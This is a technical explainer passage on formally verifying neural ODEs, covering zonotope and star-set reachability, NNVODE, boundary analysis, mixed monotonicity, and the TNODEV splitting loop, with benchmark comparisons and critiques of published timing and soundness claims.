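Rotation is the standard example. The equations dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ turn every state around the origin without changing its distance from it. Suppose a tool uses boxes and starts with a square of side 2 centred on the origin. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on one corner and needs a box of side 2.83. The tool then turns this larger box and encloses it again, repeating the process every eighth of a turn. After a full turn, the real set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Shorter steps increase this growth, which approaches e^(2π), or about 535 times, as the step size shrinks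 towards zero.

A zonotope avoids this growth because its generators turn with the set, so after a full turn it is the original square again. Some wrapping remains for a nonlinear field, because each step adds an error term, the larger set has a larger linearisation error at the next step, and reducing the number of generators adds more surplus each time. In the tanh example, the next step would shrink the surplus along with the rest of the set, but a flow that pushes neighbouring states apart would magnify it.

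In the CORA manual, Althoff and colleagues recommend polynomial zonotopes for strongly nonlinear systems. These allow products of coefficients, such as β₁β₂ or β₁², so their sides can be curved. The quadratic and cubic terms greatly increase the number of generators.

### How NNVODE combines the two

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built their 2022 tool, NNVODE, as an extension of NNV, and it later became part of NNV 2.0. It analyses a general neural ODE one layer at a time, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input set. It uses star sets for ordinary layers. For convolutional layers, the centre and vectors of the star set are images.

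When NNVODE reaches a nonlinear ODE block, it passes the set to CORA as a zonotope. A zonotope cannot represent the star set's extra inequalities, so NNVODE generally has to enclose the star set in a larger zonotope. The conversion back is exact, because a zonotope is a star set whose coefficients are constrained only to lie between −1 and 1.

A linear ODE block doesn't need CORA's linearisation. If the vector field consists of two layers without activation functions, it collapses to a single linear expression:

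W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Ax + b, with A = W₂W₁ and b = W₂b₁ + b₂.

The solution at the final time is x(T) = Mx(0) + d, where M = e^(AT) and d is the contribution of b. A star set with centre c and vectors vᵢ then becomes one with centre Mc + d and vectors Mvᵢ, under the same inequalities. The new star set is exactly the set of reachable end states, apart from rounding. In 2026, Sayed and colleagues' interval-based tool ran faster than NNV 2.0 but certified fewer digit images, mainly because a box cannot represent the set's slanted sides.

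The result is exact only for the block. In a complete classifier, approximating ReLU in the surrounding layers can still make the final enclosure too large.

### What NNVODE verified in 2022

A nonlinear block can take more than a thousand times as long to analyze as a linear one. In a cruise-control benchmark, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues paired the same neural controller with three models of the cars' motion and proved all three safe. The analysis took 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE, 14.9 seconds with the original physical model, and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear neural ODE.

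Computation time for nonlinear blocks also rose quickly with the number of state variables. On a damped oscillator, CORA's fastest zonotope method took 34 seconds with two state variables, 146 with three and 441 with four. The other three methods, which used polynomial zonotopes or set their parameters automatically, exceeded the two-hour limit with four variables. With two or three, the tightest of them gave bounds so close to the fastest method's that the difference was visible only in an enlarged plot. The team therefore used the fastest method in all later experiments with nonlinear blocks.

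They also compared NNVODE with other reachability tools. The largest nonlinear test was a controlled cartpole, a cart balancing a pole, with 12 state variables and a time horizon of 2 seconds. NNVODE took 835 seconds, while JuliaReach, which encloses paths with polynomials plus an error interval, took 36 seconds and produced a smaller enclosure. Flow*, another tool of this type, timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE. The team tried only three to five settings per tool and said they weren't experts on all the tools, so an experienced user might narrow some of these gaps.

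The image classification experiments used six classifiers trained on MNIST. The FNODE models have only fully connected layers around the ODE block, and the CNODE models also have convolutional layers. The table shows how many of 50 images NNVODE proved robust when every pixel could change by the stated amount. The times are averages per image on a desktop computer for changes of up to two grey levels.

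| Classifier | State variables in ODE block | Half a grey level | 1 grey level | 2 grey levels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE-S | 10 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 0.12 s |
| FNODE-M | 16 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 0.21 s |
| FNODE-L | 16 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 0.50 s |
| CNODE-S | 676 | 49 | 48 | 43 | 17.6 s |
| CNODE-M | 1,690 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 294 s |
| CNODE-L | 2,704 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,736 s |

At 29 minutes per image, the model in the last row takes about a day to verify on 50 images. Both the ODE block and the larger models' extra convolutional filters add to the time. The time also depends on how many pixels can change. When only 80 pixels could change, by up to 2.55 grey levels, CNODE-L needed 235 seconds per image, probably because the input set had 80 independent directions instead of 784.

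All six ODE blocks are linear. Each convolutional block compresses its state to ten numbers and then expands it again, so its matrix has rank at most 10. Differences between states can therefore change the velocity in at most ten independent directions, even when the state has 2,704 variables.

The experiments included linear blocks with thousands of state variables, but nonlinear blocks with no more than 12. Another test used randomly generated networks, each with two blocks of two to five state variables and tanh activations throughout. Computing a single reachable set took from 3 seconds to 20 minutes, and the slowest run wasn't on the largest network.

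### Following only the boundary

Another way to reduce the computation is to propagate only the boundary of the input set. The flow of a neural ODE is continuous, and so is its inverse, which recovers each starting state by running the equation backwards. The flow is therefore a homeomorphism, so it maps the boundary of a set onto the boundary of the image and the interior onto the interior. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, use this fact to verify neural ODEs and other invertible networks. Their method encloses only the outputs of the boundary, and if this enclosure lies inside the safe set, the outputs of the interior must lie there too.

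The argument fails if the safe set has a hole. If the set were a ring, the boundary's outputs could lie in the ring while the interior's outputs covered the unsafe middle. Liang and colleagues therefore require a simply connected safe set, one in which any loop can shrink to a point without leaving the set. This condition is too weak in three or more dimensions, because a hollow ball is simply connected but has an unsafe centre. The boxes in their experiments have no cavities, so this doesn't affect their results.

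One test of the method used CORA on the two-dimensional nonlinear spiral, with inputs in [1.5, 2.5] × [−0.5, 0.5] and a time horizon of 6. Dividing the boundary into 16 pieces was enough to prove safety, in 221 seconds. Dividing the whole square into 16 pieces was inconclusive, and a proof required 49 pieces and 671 seconds. Each piece took about 14 seconds in both proofs, so the time saved came from needing fewer pieces.

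This advantage depends heavily on dimension. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces. If a tool cuts every side into k parts, it gets kⁿ pieces for the whole box and 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ for the boundary, so the boundary has fewer pieces only when k is greater than 2n. In two dimensions with k = 100, the whole box has 10,000 pieces and the boundary has 400, matching an example that Liang and colleagues give for a small ordinary network. In 12 dimensions, cutting every side in half produces 4,096 pieces for the whole box and 49,152 for the boundary. Without any cuts, a 676-dimensional box is a single set with 1,352 faces. Each face is only slightly easier to enclose than the full box, since it is flat in one coordinate and just as wide in the other 675.

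Liang and colleagues plotted enclosures for the 12-dimensional cartpole, starting from a box only 0.002 wide in each dimension, but they did not report the computing time. The boundary method therefore looks most useful for systems with few state variables and large input sets.

The method also doesn't apply directly to a whole image classifier. A ReLU layer can send many inputs to the same output, and the last layer of CNODE-S reduces 676 numbers to ten. Liang and colleagues suggest applying the method to an invertible part of such a network, which could be the ODE block. For non-invertible networks that keep the same dimension, they search for interior regions where the map is still invertible and skip them. In one two-dimensional example, this left 9,071 of 40,000 cells to analyse.

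### What newer tools add

Development since 2022 has mostly gone into other kinds of network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes NNV3, the current version of NNV, which still supports neural ODEs. Its new features concern errors in a network's weights, graph networks, video and fairness. None of the NNV3 experiments that Tumlin and colleagues report involves a neural ODE.

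The video extension is still relevant to perception because it uses the same star set definition, with whole video clips as the centre and vectors. NNV3 proved that an ordinary classifier of four-frame digit videos was robust to changes of up to three grey levels on 7 of 10 clips, taking about 36 seconds per clip. Longer or larger clips need more vectors and therefore more memory.

When a user asks whether one set lies inside another, CORA's 2026 version reports both the answer and whether it is certain. In earlier versions, "false" could mean either that the set was not inside the other or that CORA could not determine whether it was.

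ModelVerification.jl, a Julia toolbox from Carnegie Mellon University, verifies neural ODEs and several kinds of ordinary network through one interface. *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024) includes a short program that verifies a neural ODE with Taylor models, the polynomial-plus-interval sets that JuliaReach also uses. The program can halve the input box when the first enclosure is inconclusive, although Sayed and colleagues list the tool as lacking such refinement for neural ODEs. Wei and colleagues measured performance only on residual networks and on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, so it is unknown how large a neural ODE the tool can handle.

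## How does mixed monotonicity bound the outputs with one simulation?

Zonotope methods follow a set in many short steps and compute a new error bound at each one. It takes less computation to store the enclosure as a box and simulate only two corners, the one where every coordinate is lowest and the one where every coordinate is highest. This works directly if the system preserves order, meaning that a path that starts lower than another in every coordinate stays lower. Most neural ODEs don't, but mixed monotonicity is a way to build a system that does, with twice as many variables. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, apply it to neural ODEs using TIRA, a toolbox for computing interval enclosures that Meyer, Devonport and Arcak introduced in 2019.

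### Systems that preserve order

Suppose two rooms exchange heat through a wall, and x₁ and x₂ are their temperatures:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

If both rooms start warmer, both stay warmer, because raising one temperature only pushes the other up. This means every off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian is positive or zero, and a system with this property is called monotone. For any box of starting temperatures, simulating the coldest and warmest corners gives the smallest box that contains all the possible temperatures at each later time.

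If one sign changes, so that dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂, a higher x₁ pushes x₂ down, and the path from the lowest corner may no longer stay lowest. Finding how fast x₂ could fall then requires combining the lowest x₂ with the highest x₁. Mixed monotonicity makes this choice between lowest and highest values for every pair of coordinates.

### From the tube to the doubled system

The method starts with a box that contains the reachable tube, which Sayed and colleagues obtain from CORA. They then bound each entry of the Jacobian over this box with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Jᵢⱼ measures how coordinate j affects the velocity of coordinate i, so its range shows whether increasing coordinate j always raises that velocity, always lowers it, or could do either.

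These ranges determine a decomposition function g(x, x̂), which takes two states instead of one. It has to meet three conditions:

- If the two states are the same, g gives the original vector field: g(x, x) = f(x).
- Raising any coordinate of x other than the i-th never lowers gᵢ.
- Raising any coordinate of x̂ never raises gᵢ.

The function gᵢ uses coordinate j of x if Jᵢⱼ is never negative, and coordinate j of x̂ if Jᵢⱼ is never positive. An entry that can have either sign needs a correction. For example, if J₁₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.5, g₁ uses x₂ and adds the term 0.2(x₂ − x̂₂). The slope of g₁ is then between 0 and 0.7 with respect to x₂ and equal to −0.2 with respect to x̂₂. The added term vanishes when the two states are equal, so g still agrees with f, but it widens the enclosure. If x₂ has a range of 0.1, the correction moves each bound on x₁ outward by an extra 0.02 per unit of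 time.

The last step is to simulate the doubled system. With l for the lower bounds and h for the upper bounds, it is

dl/dt = g(l, h), dh/dt = g(h, l),

where l starts at the lowest corner of the input box and h at the highest. At the final time T, the enclosure is the box between l(T) and h(T). A neural ODE with n state variables therefore needs a single simulation with 2n variables.

### Why no path can leave the box

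Take any path x(t) that starts in the input box. Before it can fall below the lower bound in coordinate i, it has to touch that bound. At that moment xᵢ = lᵢ, and every other coordinate still lies between its bounds, so

fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(x, x) ≥ gᵢ(l, h).

The inequality holds because lowering the other coordinates of the first state to l can't raise gᵢ, and neither can raising the second state to h. The path's velocity is therefore at least as high as the bound's, so the path can't cross the bound. The same argument applies to the upper bounds. The Jacobian's diagonal entries need no correction because xᵢ = lᵢ at the moment of contact.

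This argument is valid only if the Jacobian bounds hold throughout the box between l and h, because g evaluates f at points that combine coordinates of both. The real paths stay inside the tube, but the simulated box can grow beyond it. This matters in practice for the two-dimensional spiral, where the final box is about four times as wide as the enclosure from NNV 2.0. The procedure Sayed and colleagues describe does not check for this. Bounds that hold for every state would avoid the problem. They are easy to find for the spiral, whose Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of tanh slopes. Those slopes always lie between 0 and 1, so each entry of the Jacobian has a fixed range. However, these ranges are wider, which makes the enclosure looser.

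### A two-dimensional example

Consider the altered system from above:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂.

Its flow turns every state clockwise around the origin while shrinking its distance from the origin by a factor of e^(−t). Let the input box be [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1], which has width 0.2 in both coordinates. The Jacobian is constant, so the example needs no tube and no corrections. Its only negative entry off the diagonal is the effect of x₁ on x₂, so the doubled system is

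dl₁/dt = −l₁ + l₂, dl₂/dt = −h₁ − l₂,

dh₁/dt = −h₁ + h₂, dh₂/dt = −l₁ − h₂.

Subtracting the lower bounds from the upper ones gives equations for the widths w₁ and w₂:

dw₁/dt = −w₁ + w₂, dw₂/dt = w₁ − w₂.

Both widths start at 0.2, so their rates of change are zero and the box never changes size. At time 1, the box is [0.099, 0.299] × [−0.410, −0.210].

The real outputs form a square of side 0.074, rotated by one radian, or about 57 degrees. The exact solution is x(1) = Mx(0), where the rows of M are (0.199, 0.310) and (−0.310, 0.199). Adding the absolute values in either row and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.102, the width of the tightest box around the square. The computed box is almost twice as wide as necessary in each direction and has 7.4 times the area of the real set.

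The doubled system drops the signs at every instant, while the tightest box drops them only once, after the flow has finished. In the equation for w₂, the −1 in the Jacobian has become +1. The result is the same as re-enclosing the set in a box after infinitely short steps, which is the worst case of the wrapping effect. For the pure rotation described earlier, the doubled system gives exactly the 535-fold growth per turn. In this example, wrapping expands the box as fast as the flow contracts it.

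No other valid decomposition function would give tighter bounds here, because g₂(l, h) is already the lowest velocity of x₂ on the lower edge of the box.

### Incremental, boundary and sampled-data variants

Sayed and colleagues call the basic procedure single-step because it simulates the whole time horizon at once. Their incremental variant divides the horizon into short intervals and uses the box at the end of each one as the input to the next. Restarting from the box with the same g would only continue the same simulation, so this variant can help only if the Jacobian has a narrower range over a short interval than over the whole tube.

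The boundary variant treats each face of the input box as a separate flat box and encloses all the results together. By the continuity argument for following only the boundary, this enclosure also contains the interior's outputs. In the example above, each edge has width 0.2 in one coordinate and zero in the other, and the four resulting boxes fit inside a box of width 0.175, which is better than 0.2 but still far from 0.102. The variant needs one simulation per face, so the number of simulations grows only linearly with dimension.

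Sampled-data mixed monotonicity also uses the signs, but it treats the whole flow up to time T as one function and bounds the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) applies the same kind of formula to ordinary networks. For each output, the method evaluates the function at two opposite corners of the input box, chosen by the signs of the derivatives, and widens the result wherever a sign is uncertain. In the two-dimensional example, the derivative of the flow is the matrix M, so this approach gives the tightest box, with width 0.102. For a nonlinear neural ODE, the derivative of the flow solves another differential equation. The tool has to bound that solution first, and the bounds can become very wide.

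Meyer faced a similar choice between bounding the derivative of a whole network at once, which gives wide ranges, and going layer by layer, which ignores how the layers depend on the original input. He ran the method on every group of consecutive layers and kept the overlap of the results. The same idea works for a neural ODE because every sound variant produces a box that contains all the outputs, so the overlap of those boxes contains them too.

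### Measured times and tightness

Sayed and colleagues compared their variants with CORA and NNV 2.0 on two systems: the nonlinear spiral, with a time horizon of 1, and a fixed-point attractor, with a time horizon of 2. The attractor is a five-variable system that comes from a recurrent neural network. Its equation is dx/dt = τx + W tanh(x), where τ is −0.000001. The table gives running times in seconds and a tightness score, for which lower is better. The attractor has three scores, one for each of the planes x₁–x₂, x₃–x₄ and x₄–x₅.

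| Method | Spiral: time | Spiral: score | Attractor: time | Attractor: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 19.64 | 1.61 | 13.22 | 1.33, 1.11, 1.13 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.83 | 1.15 | 109.1 | 1.18, 0.99, 1.08 |
| NNV 2.0 | 17.25 | 1.71 | 11.98 | 2.52, 8.74, 2.43 |
| Mixed monotonicity, single-step | 0.66 | 24.59 | 0.83 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 |
| Mixed monotonicity, incremental | 63.13 | 24.59 | 25.41 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 |
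| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 2.84 | 12.05 | 7.06 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 |
| Sampled-data, single-step | 0.95 | 12.14 | 1.34 | 33.57, 40.67, 8.05 |
| Sampled-data, incremental | 111.16 | 23.24 | 48.06 | 18.92, 43.64, 5.50 |
| Sampled-data, boundary | 4.35 | 12.14 | 12.76 | 33.57, 40.67, 8.05 |

The slides and poster don't define the score, but it behaves like the enclosure's area in a plane divided by an estimate of the real set's area based on sampled outputs. On the spiral, the single-step score is about 14 times that of NNV 2.0. In a later measurement, the single-step box was 4.0 times as wide as NNV's, so it had 16 times the area.

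If this reading is right, a perfect fit would score 1, and no sound enclosure could score less against the true area. Yet one entry, for CORA's boundary method on the attractor, is 0.99. Sampling alone doesn't explain this, because samples cover slightly less than the real set, which raises the score. The reference is probably a box or similar outline around the samples. Such an outline can have a larger area than a slanted set inside it, so a tight zonotope could score below 1 without missing any output. Differences of a few hundredths in this table therefore mean little.

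The single-step method is the fastest on both systems. It ran 30 times as fast as CORA and 26 times as fast as NNV 2.0 on the spiral, and 16 and 14 times as fast on the attractor. The headlines on the slides by Sayed and colleagues give different ratios, with 25 and 6 for the spiral and 131 for CORA on the attractor. The 131 comes from comparing the method with CORA's much slower boundary run.

How much tightness the method loses depends on the system. On the spiral, which rotates its input set much like the worked example, the single-step enclosure has about 15 times the area of CORA's. On the attractor, it is tighter than NNV's in all three planes. Since NNV relies on CORA here, the difference between NNV and CORA probably comes from settings such as step size rather than from the shape of the sets.

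On the spiral, the incremental variant took 96 times as long as the single-step method and produced no tighter bounds. The boundary variant halved the area on the spiral but changed nothing on the attractor. This is because the first two columns of W are zero, so x₁ and x₂ have no effect on the other variables. Fixing x₁ at one end of its range therefore does not change the bounds on the other four coordinates, and fixing x₂ does not change the bounds on x₁.

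### Is CORA's tube included in the time?

The method needs a tube to bound the Jacobian, and that tube comes from CORA, one of the tools the method is meant to be faster than. A CORA run like the one in the table takes 19.64 seconds on the spiral. Adding the single-step method's 0.66 seconds would bring the total to 20.30 seconds, longer than running CORA alone, and the user would already have CORA's tighter enclosure.

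The reported times therefore can't include a CORA run of that kind. In the TNODEV paper, Sayed and colleagues list the computations in one call as the Jacobian bounds, the corrections and the simulation, but not the tube. They report that a single call takes 0.30 seconds on the spiral and 0.32 seconds on the attractor, while CORA takes 24.99 and 12.34 seconds, so the speed-ups are 83 and 39.

If the times leave out the tube, they understate how long the method takes. If they include a tube from a coarser, faster CORA run, then CORA can produce a sound enclosure in under a third of a second, and the 25-second run is the wrong baseline. A fairer test would loosen CORA's settings until its enclosure was as wide as the box and then compare the times.

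In the same paper's full verification runs, when TNODEV split the input set into parts, it took about 3 to 4 seconds per part analysed for both the spiral and the attractor. That is roughly ten times the reported time for a single call. This suggests that a call takes longer in practice, but the figure doesn't isolate the time spent computing the tube, because some of the extra time goes into searching for counterexamples and probably into starting up the software.

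The speed advantage could still be real. A tube for the whole input set also covers every part of that set, so a verifier could compute the tube once and reuse it for hundreds of parts. Jacobian bounds that hold for every state would remove the need for CORA. Neither saving is listed separately in the published times.

### The error of the numerical solver

The proof that no path leaves the box applies to the exact solution of the doubled system. Sayed and colleagues approximate this solution with an ordinary numerical solver and give no bound on its error, although they describe the method as sound. CORA, by contrast, encloses its linearisation error at every step.

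The scalar equation dx/dt = −x shows how this can go wrong. It has one variable, so the doubled system is two copies of it, one for each end of the input interval. For inputs in [0.8, 1.2], ten Euler steps give an upper bound of 0.418, but the correct value is 0.441, so the computed interval misses some true outputs. A standard fourth-order method with the same ten steps reduces the error to less than a millionth, but not to zero.

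In the two-dimensional example, even the Euler error would be harmless, because the box has about 0.05 to spare on every side. The risk is greatest where mixed monotonicity works well enough to give a tight box, which has no slack to absorb errors. On the attractor, the box is on average 0.03 wide and the fifth coordinate ends near 2.4. MATLAB's most common solver, at its default setting, accepts an estimated error in each step of up to a thousandth of the state's size, or 0.0024 for this coordinate. The true error is usually much smaller, but the estimate is not a guaranteed bound on it.

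The box does not account for the solver's numerical error, so a safe verdict can be trusted in practice if its margin is wide, but it is not a proof if it depends on the third decimal place. Using a solver that encloses its own error, or adding a proven error bound to the box, would make the verdict rigorous.

### Does the method scale to perception models?

Sayed and colleagues describe the method in the published paper's abstract as particularly suited to high-dimensional and real-time applications. They tested it on two systems, one with two variables and the other with five.

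Sayed and colleagues later applied mixed monotonicity to the linear ODE blocks of two image classifiers, CNODE-S and CNODE-M, which have 676 and 1,690 state variables. When every pixel could change, the method proved no image robust within its limits on time and effort. It succeeded only on individual images in which a single pixel could change, and took about 26 minutes for each. They attribute the poor results to the wrapping effect and used the exact matrix solution for these blocks instead.

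The box can widen much faster in systems with many variables. In any linear system, its widths follow the original matrix with every off-diagonal entry replaced by its absolute value, so positive and negative influences that would cancel in the real flow add up instead. Suppose a 676-variable system had zeros on the diagonal and entries of size 0.01 everywhere else. Each row would have 675 of these entries, so the widths would grow at a rate of 6.75, which multiplies them by about 850 over one unit of time. The single simulation would still take little compute, but the box would be too wide to be useful.

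The method looks better suited to systems with few variables, or to larger ones in which each variable depends on only a few others. A neural ODE block in an image classifier usually has neither property.

### Controllers and networks built for the purpose

Earlier work applied the doubled system to machines with neural controllers. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) combines a decomposition function for the physical system with bounds on the controller's output from an existing network verifier. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes a version that uses CROWN, a verifier that encloses a network's output between two linear functions. In these systems, engineers know the physical equations and the network supplies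 only the control signal. In a neural ODE, the network is the whole vector field, so the method depends entirely on bounds on the network's Jacobian.

Other bounds are possible because a function can have many decompositions. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1|, whose range on [0, 2] is [0, 1]. The paper writes f as the difference of two increasing functions and bounds it by evaluating them at opposite ends of the input interval. Decomposing f as x − 2max(x − 1, 0) gives the enclosure [−2, 2], while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. The paper also proves that no decomposition of this form can give an interval narrower than 2, so even the best one is twice as wide as the true range.

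They solve this by building the network as such a difference from the start and penalising wide enclosures during training. Bounding the output then takes two ordinary evaluations of the network. The trained enclosures came within 0.5 per cent of the smallest size that this form allows, with little loss of accuracy. On a pendulum, for instance, the networks explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in the data, against 99.4 per cent for ordinary ones. The other benchmarks were a set of water tanks and two mathematical formulas. All the networks compute their output directly, without a differential equation. If such a network served as the vector field of a neural ODE, it would have a built-in decomposition function, valid for every state, and the method would need neither a tube nor bounds on the Jacobian.

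## What can be done when a single enclosure is too loose?

If one enclosure is too loose to show whether a property holds, a verifier can split the input set into smaller sets and enclose the outputs of each one. Smaller sets generally have tighter enclosures. If all the enclosures lie inside the safe set, the property holds for every input in the original set. This method works well with a handful of state variables, but the number of smaller sets grows far too quickly with the number of variables for the method to be practical on the pixels of an image.

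TNODEV, a 2026 tool by Sayed and colleagues, automates this process for neural ODEs. It uses boxes from mixed monotonicity, which are loose but quick to compute, and compensates by computing many of them.

### The verification loop

Sayed and colleagues call each part of the input set a cell. TNODEV goes through the following steps:

1. Look for a counterexample. The tool simulates the model from the corners of the input box, from its centre and from some random points. If any output breaks the specification, it returns "falsified" along with the path it found.
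2. Enclose. The whole input box is the first cell in a queue. The tool takes cells from the queue and computes a box around the outputs of each.
3. Check. If a cell's output box meets the specification, the tool marks the cell as safe.
4. Split. If not, it halves the cell along one coordinate and adds both halves to the queue.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. An empty queue means "safe". If the tool reaches its limit on iterations or time first, it returns "unknown".

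The cells don't depend on one another, so the tool can process many of them in parallel.

The two-dimensional example from the previous section illustrates the loop. Its input box is [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1]. Suppose the specification requires x₁ to be at most 0.275 at time 1. Starting from the corners of the box, x₁ is at most 0.250 at that time, so the search finds no counterexample. The first enclosure reaches 0.299, above the limit, so the tool cuts the input box in half at x₁ = 1.

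The left half has an upper bound of 0.260 and is safe. The right half has an upper bound of 0.280, so the tool cuts it again, this time along x₂. The two quarters have upper bounds of 0.274 and 0.243, which completes the proof. The proof took five enclosures and ended with three safe cells. In general, a proof that ends with L cells takes 2L − 1 enclosures, because each cut replaces one cell with two.

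TNODEV searches for counterexamples only once, before the loop starts. If the simulations miss a small unsafe region, the tool keeps splitting the cells around it until the budget runs out, and then returns "unknown". *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a similar loop for ordinary networks that searches for a counterexample inside every undecided cell. This takes more computation per cell but gives the verifier more chances to find a counterexample.

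### Was TNODEV the first?

The loop is a form of branch and bound, a standard way to search a large space by dividing it and bounding each part. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on neural controllers, describes it as background and cites work on ordinary networks from 2020 and 2021. Sayed and colleagues claim to be first only for neural ODEs. Their narrower claim is that no earlier sound verifier for neural ODEs combined reachability, a search for counterexamples and repeated splitting in one tool. In their conclusion, they claim more broadly that no earlier neural ODE verifier used refinement to recover precision.

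The broader claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 example program by Wei and colleagues, which splits a neural ODE's undecided input sets in half, for up to ten iterations. The documentation of their toolbox, ModelVerification.jl, supports this reading. Intelligent Control Lab's *Flow* describes a general loop that encloses a branch of the input set, checks it, and then returns a counterexample or splits the branch. Intelligent Control Lab's *Propagation* lists a function that does the enclosing step for neural ODEs.

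Unlike Wei and colleagues, Sayed and colleagues measured how well their loop works on neural ODEs, using several systems and three splitting rules. These measurements are a contribution even if the idea of refining a neural ODE's input set was not new.

### How quickly splitting tightens the bounds

In the two-dimensional example, the tightest possible box around all the outputs has width 0.102 in each coordinate, but mixed monotonicity gives a box of width 0.2. Suppose the verifier divides each side of the input box into N equal parts. Each of the N² cells then has an output box of width 0.2/N. The centres of these boxes follow the exact flow, so they spread over a width of 0.102(1 − 1/N). The smallest box around all of them has width

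0.102(1 − 1/N) + 0.2/N.

The width is 0.151 with 4 cells and 0.126 with 16. The surplus over the ideal width is 0.098/N, where N is the number of parts per side, so halving the surplus requires doubling N. That takes four times as many cells in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve.

A verifier rarely needs such a uniform grid. In the worked example, it did not split the left half because that half was already safe. The number of cells also depends on how far the real outputs lie from the boundary of the safe set. A few cuts may be enough if the outputs are well inside, but if they touch the boundary, the loop may never finish, even though the model is safe.

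### Three rules for choosing where to cut

TNODEV offers three rules for choosing which coordinate to halve. Below, rᵢ is half the width of the cell in coordinate i.

**The naive rule** cuts the widest side, so it picks the coordinate with the largest rᵢ. It needs no extra computation.

**The sensitivity rule**, which Sayed and colleagues call most-sensitive-input-radius, also considers how strongly each coordinate affects the vector field. It picks the coordinate with the largest score

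sᵢ = rᵢ · maxₖ |Jₖᵢ|,

where |Jₖᵢ| is the largest size that this entry of the Jacobian can have anywhere in the cell. Computing the scores takes one pass through the network with interval arithmetic, which costs very little compared with an enclosure. The idea has a precedent in ReluVal, a verifier for ordinary networks that *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes as choosing its input splits from gradient information.

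**The width-gradient rule**, or interval-norm-gradient, shifts the whole cell by a small distance δ along each coordinate j in turn, without changing its size, and recomputes the enclosure. If w is the sum of the enclosure's widths, the rule estimates

gⱼ = (w(shifted cell) − w(original cell)) / δ

and cuts the coordinate for which gⱼ is largest in size. This takes one extra enclosure per coordinate, so each cut in a 12-variable system costs 12 extra enclosures.

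Sayed and colleagues tested the three rules on six systems, with a limit of 5,000 iterations or two hours. Of the 18 runs, 14 proved the system safe. The table shows four of the systems. The other two are cruise-control models, on which the naive and sensitivity rules succeeded and the width-gradient rule ran out of time.

| System | State variables | Naive rule | Sensitivity rule | Width-gradient rule |
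|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 31 iterations, 6.8 s | 29 iterations, 6.5 s | Unknown after 5,000 iterations, 13 min |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5 iterations, 15.6 s | 3 iterations, 10.8 s | 11 iterations, 47.0 s |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 17 iterations, 53.8 s | 9 iterations, 34.5 s | 3 iterations, 53.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 2,037 iterations, 164 s | 63 iterations, 56 s | Unknown after 5,000 iterations, 54 min |

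Every successful run fits the 2L − 1 formula, so each iteration here corresponds to one cell. For example, the cart-pole proof with the naive rule ended with 1,019 safe cells.

The rules differ most on the cart-pole, where the naive rule needed 1,019 cells and the sensitivity rule needed 32. All 12 sides of the cart-pole's input box have the same width, so the naive rule has no basis for choosing which to halve. Each round of halving doubles the number of cells, so each unnecessary round doubles the work. Five rounds produce 32 cells, while halving ten coordinates once each would produce 1,024, close to the naive rule's total.

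The sensitivity rule cut the number of cells by a factor of 32 but the running time by only 2.9, because each cell took about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 0.08 in the naive run. A likely reason is that a long queue keeps all 16 processor cores busy, while a short one leaves many idle and spreads the start-up time over fewer cells. On the nonlinear cruise-control model, the sensitivity rule needed slightly fewer iterations than the naive rule but took about ten minutes longer.

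The sensitivity rule can also miss a coordinate that matters, because it is based on the vector field and not on the flow. If a coordinate stays constant and affects no others, its column of the Jacobian is zero, so the rule never cuts it, even though its full input width carries over to the output. The first two coordinates of the attractor come close to this case. Ignoring them did no harm in the test, but it would if the safe set were too narrow in one of them.

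### Why the width-gradient rule fails

All four undecided runs used the width-gradient rule. Sayed and colleagues blame the computation needed for the extra enclosures and the poor choices that local estimates can lead to. The extra computation can't explain the undecided run on the linear spiral, where the rule used 5,000 iterations on a problem that the other rules solved in about 30.

That case has a simpler explanation. In a linear system, the width of the mixed-monotonicity box depends only on the width of the cell, so shifting the cell leaves w unchanged and every gⱼ is zero apart from numerical error. The choice of coordinate is then either random or always the same, and if it is always the same, the other side never gets shorter.

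The cart-pole may have the same problem. Its input box is only 0.0002 wide in each coordinate, and over such a short distance even a curved vector field is almost linear. A diagram on Sayed's slides from January 2026 shows the verifier taking the first set from the queue, splitting it, and adding the halves to the queue. If the tested version used this order, it had cut some cells 12 times by the end of the run without proving any of them safe. The sensitivity rule needed about five cuts per cell.

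More fundamentally, the rule measures how the enclosure changes when a cell moves, but the verifier needs an estimate of how much the enclosure would shrink after a cut. *When to Trust AI* describes BaBSB, a method for ordinary networks that roughly estimates this improvement for each input dimension. A similar estimate should suit neural ODEs better than the current rule, but it would need to take little compute.

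### How hard were the tests?

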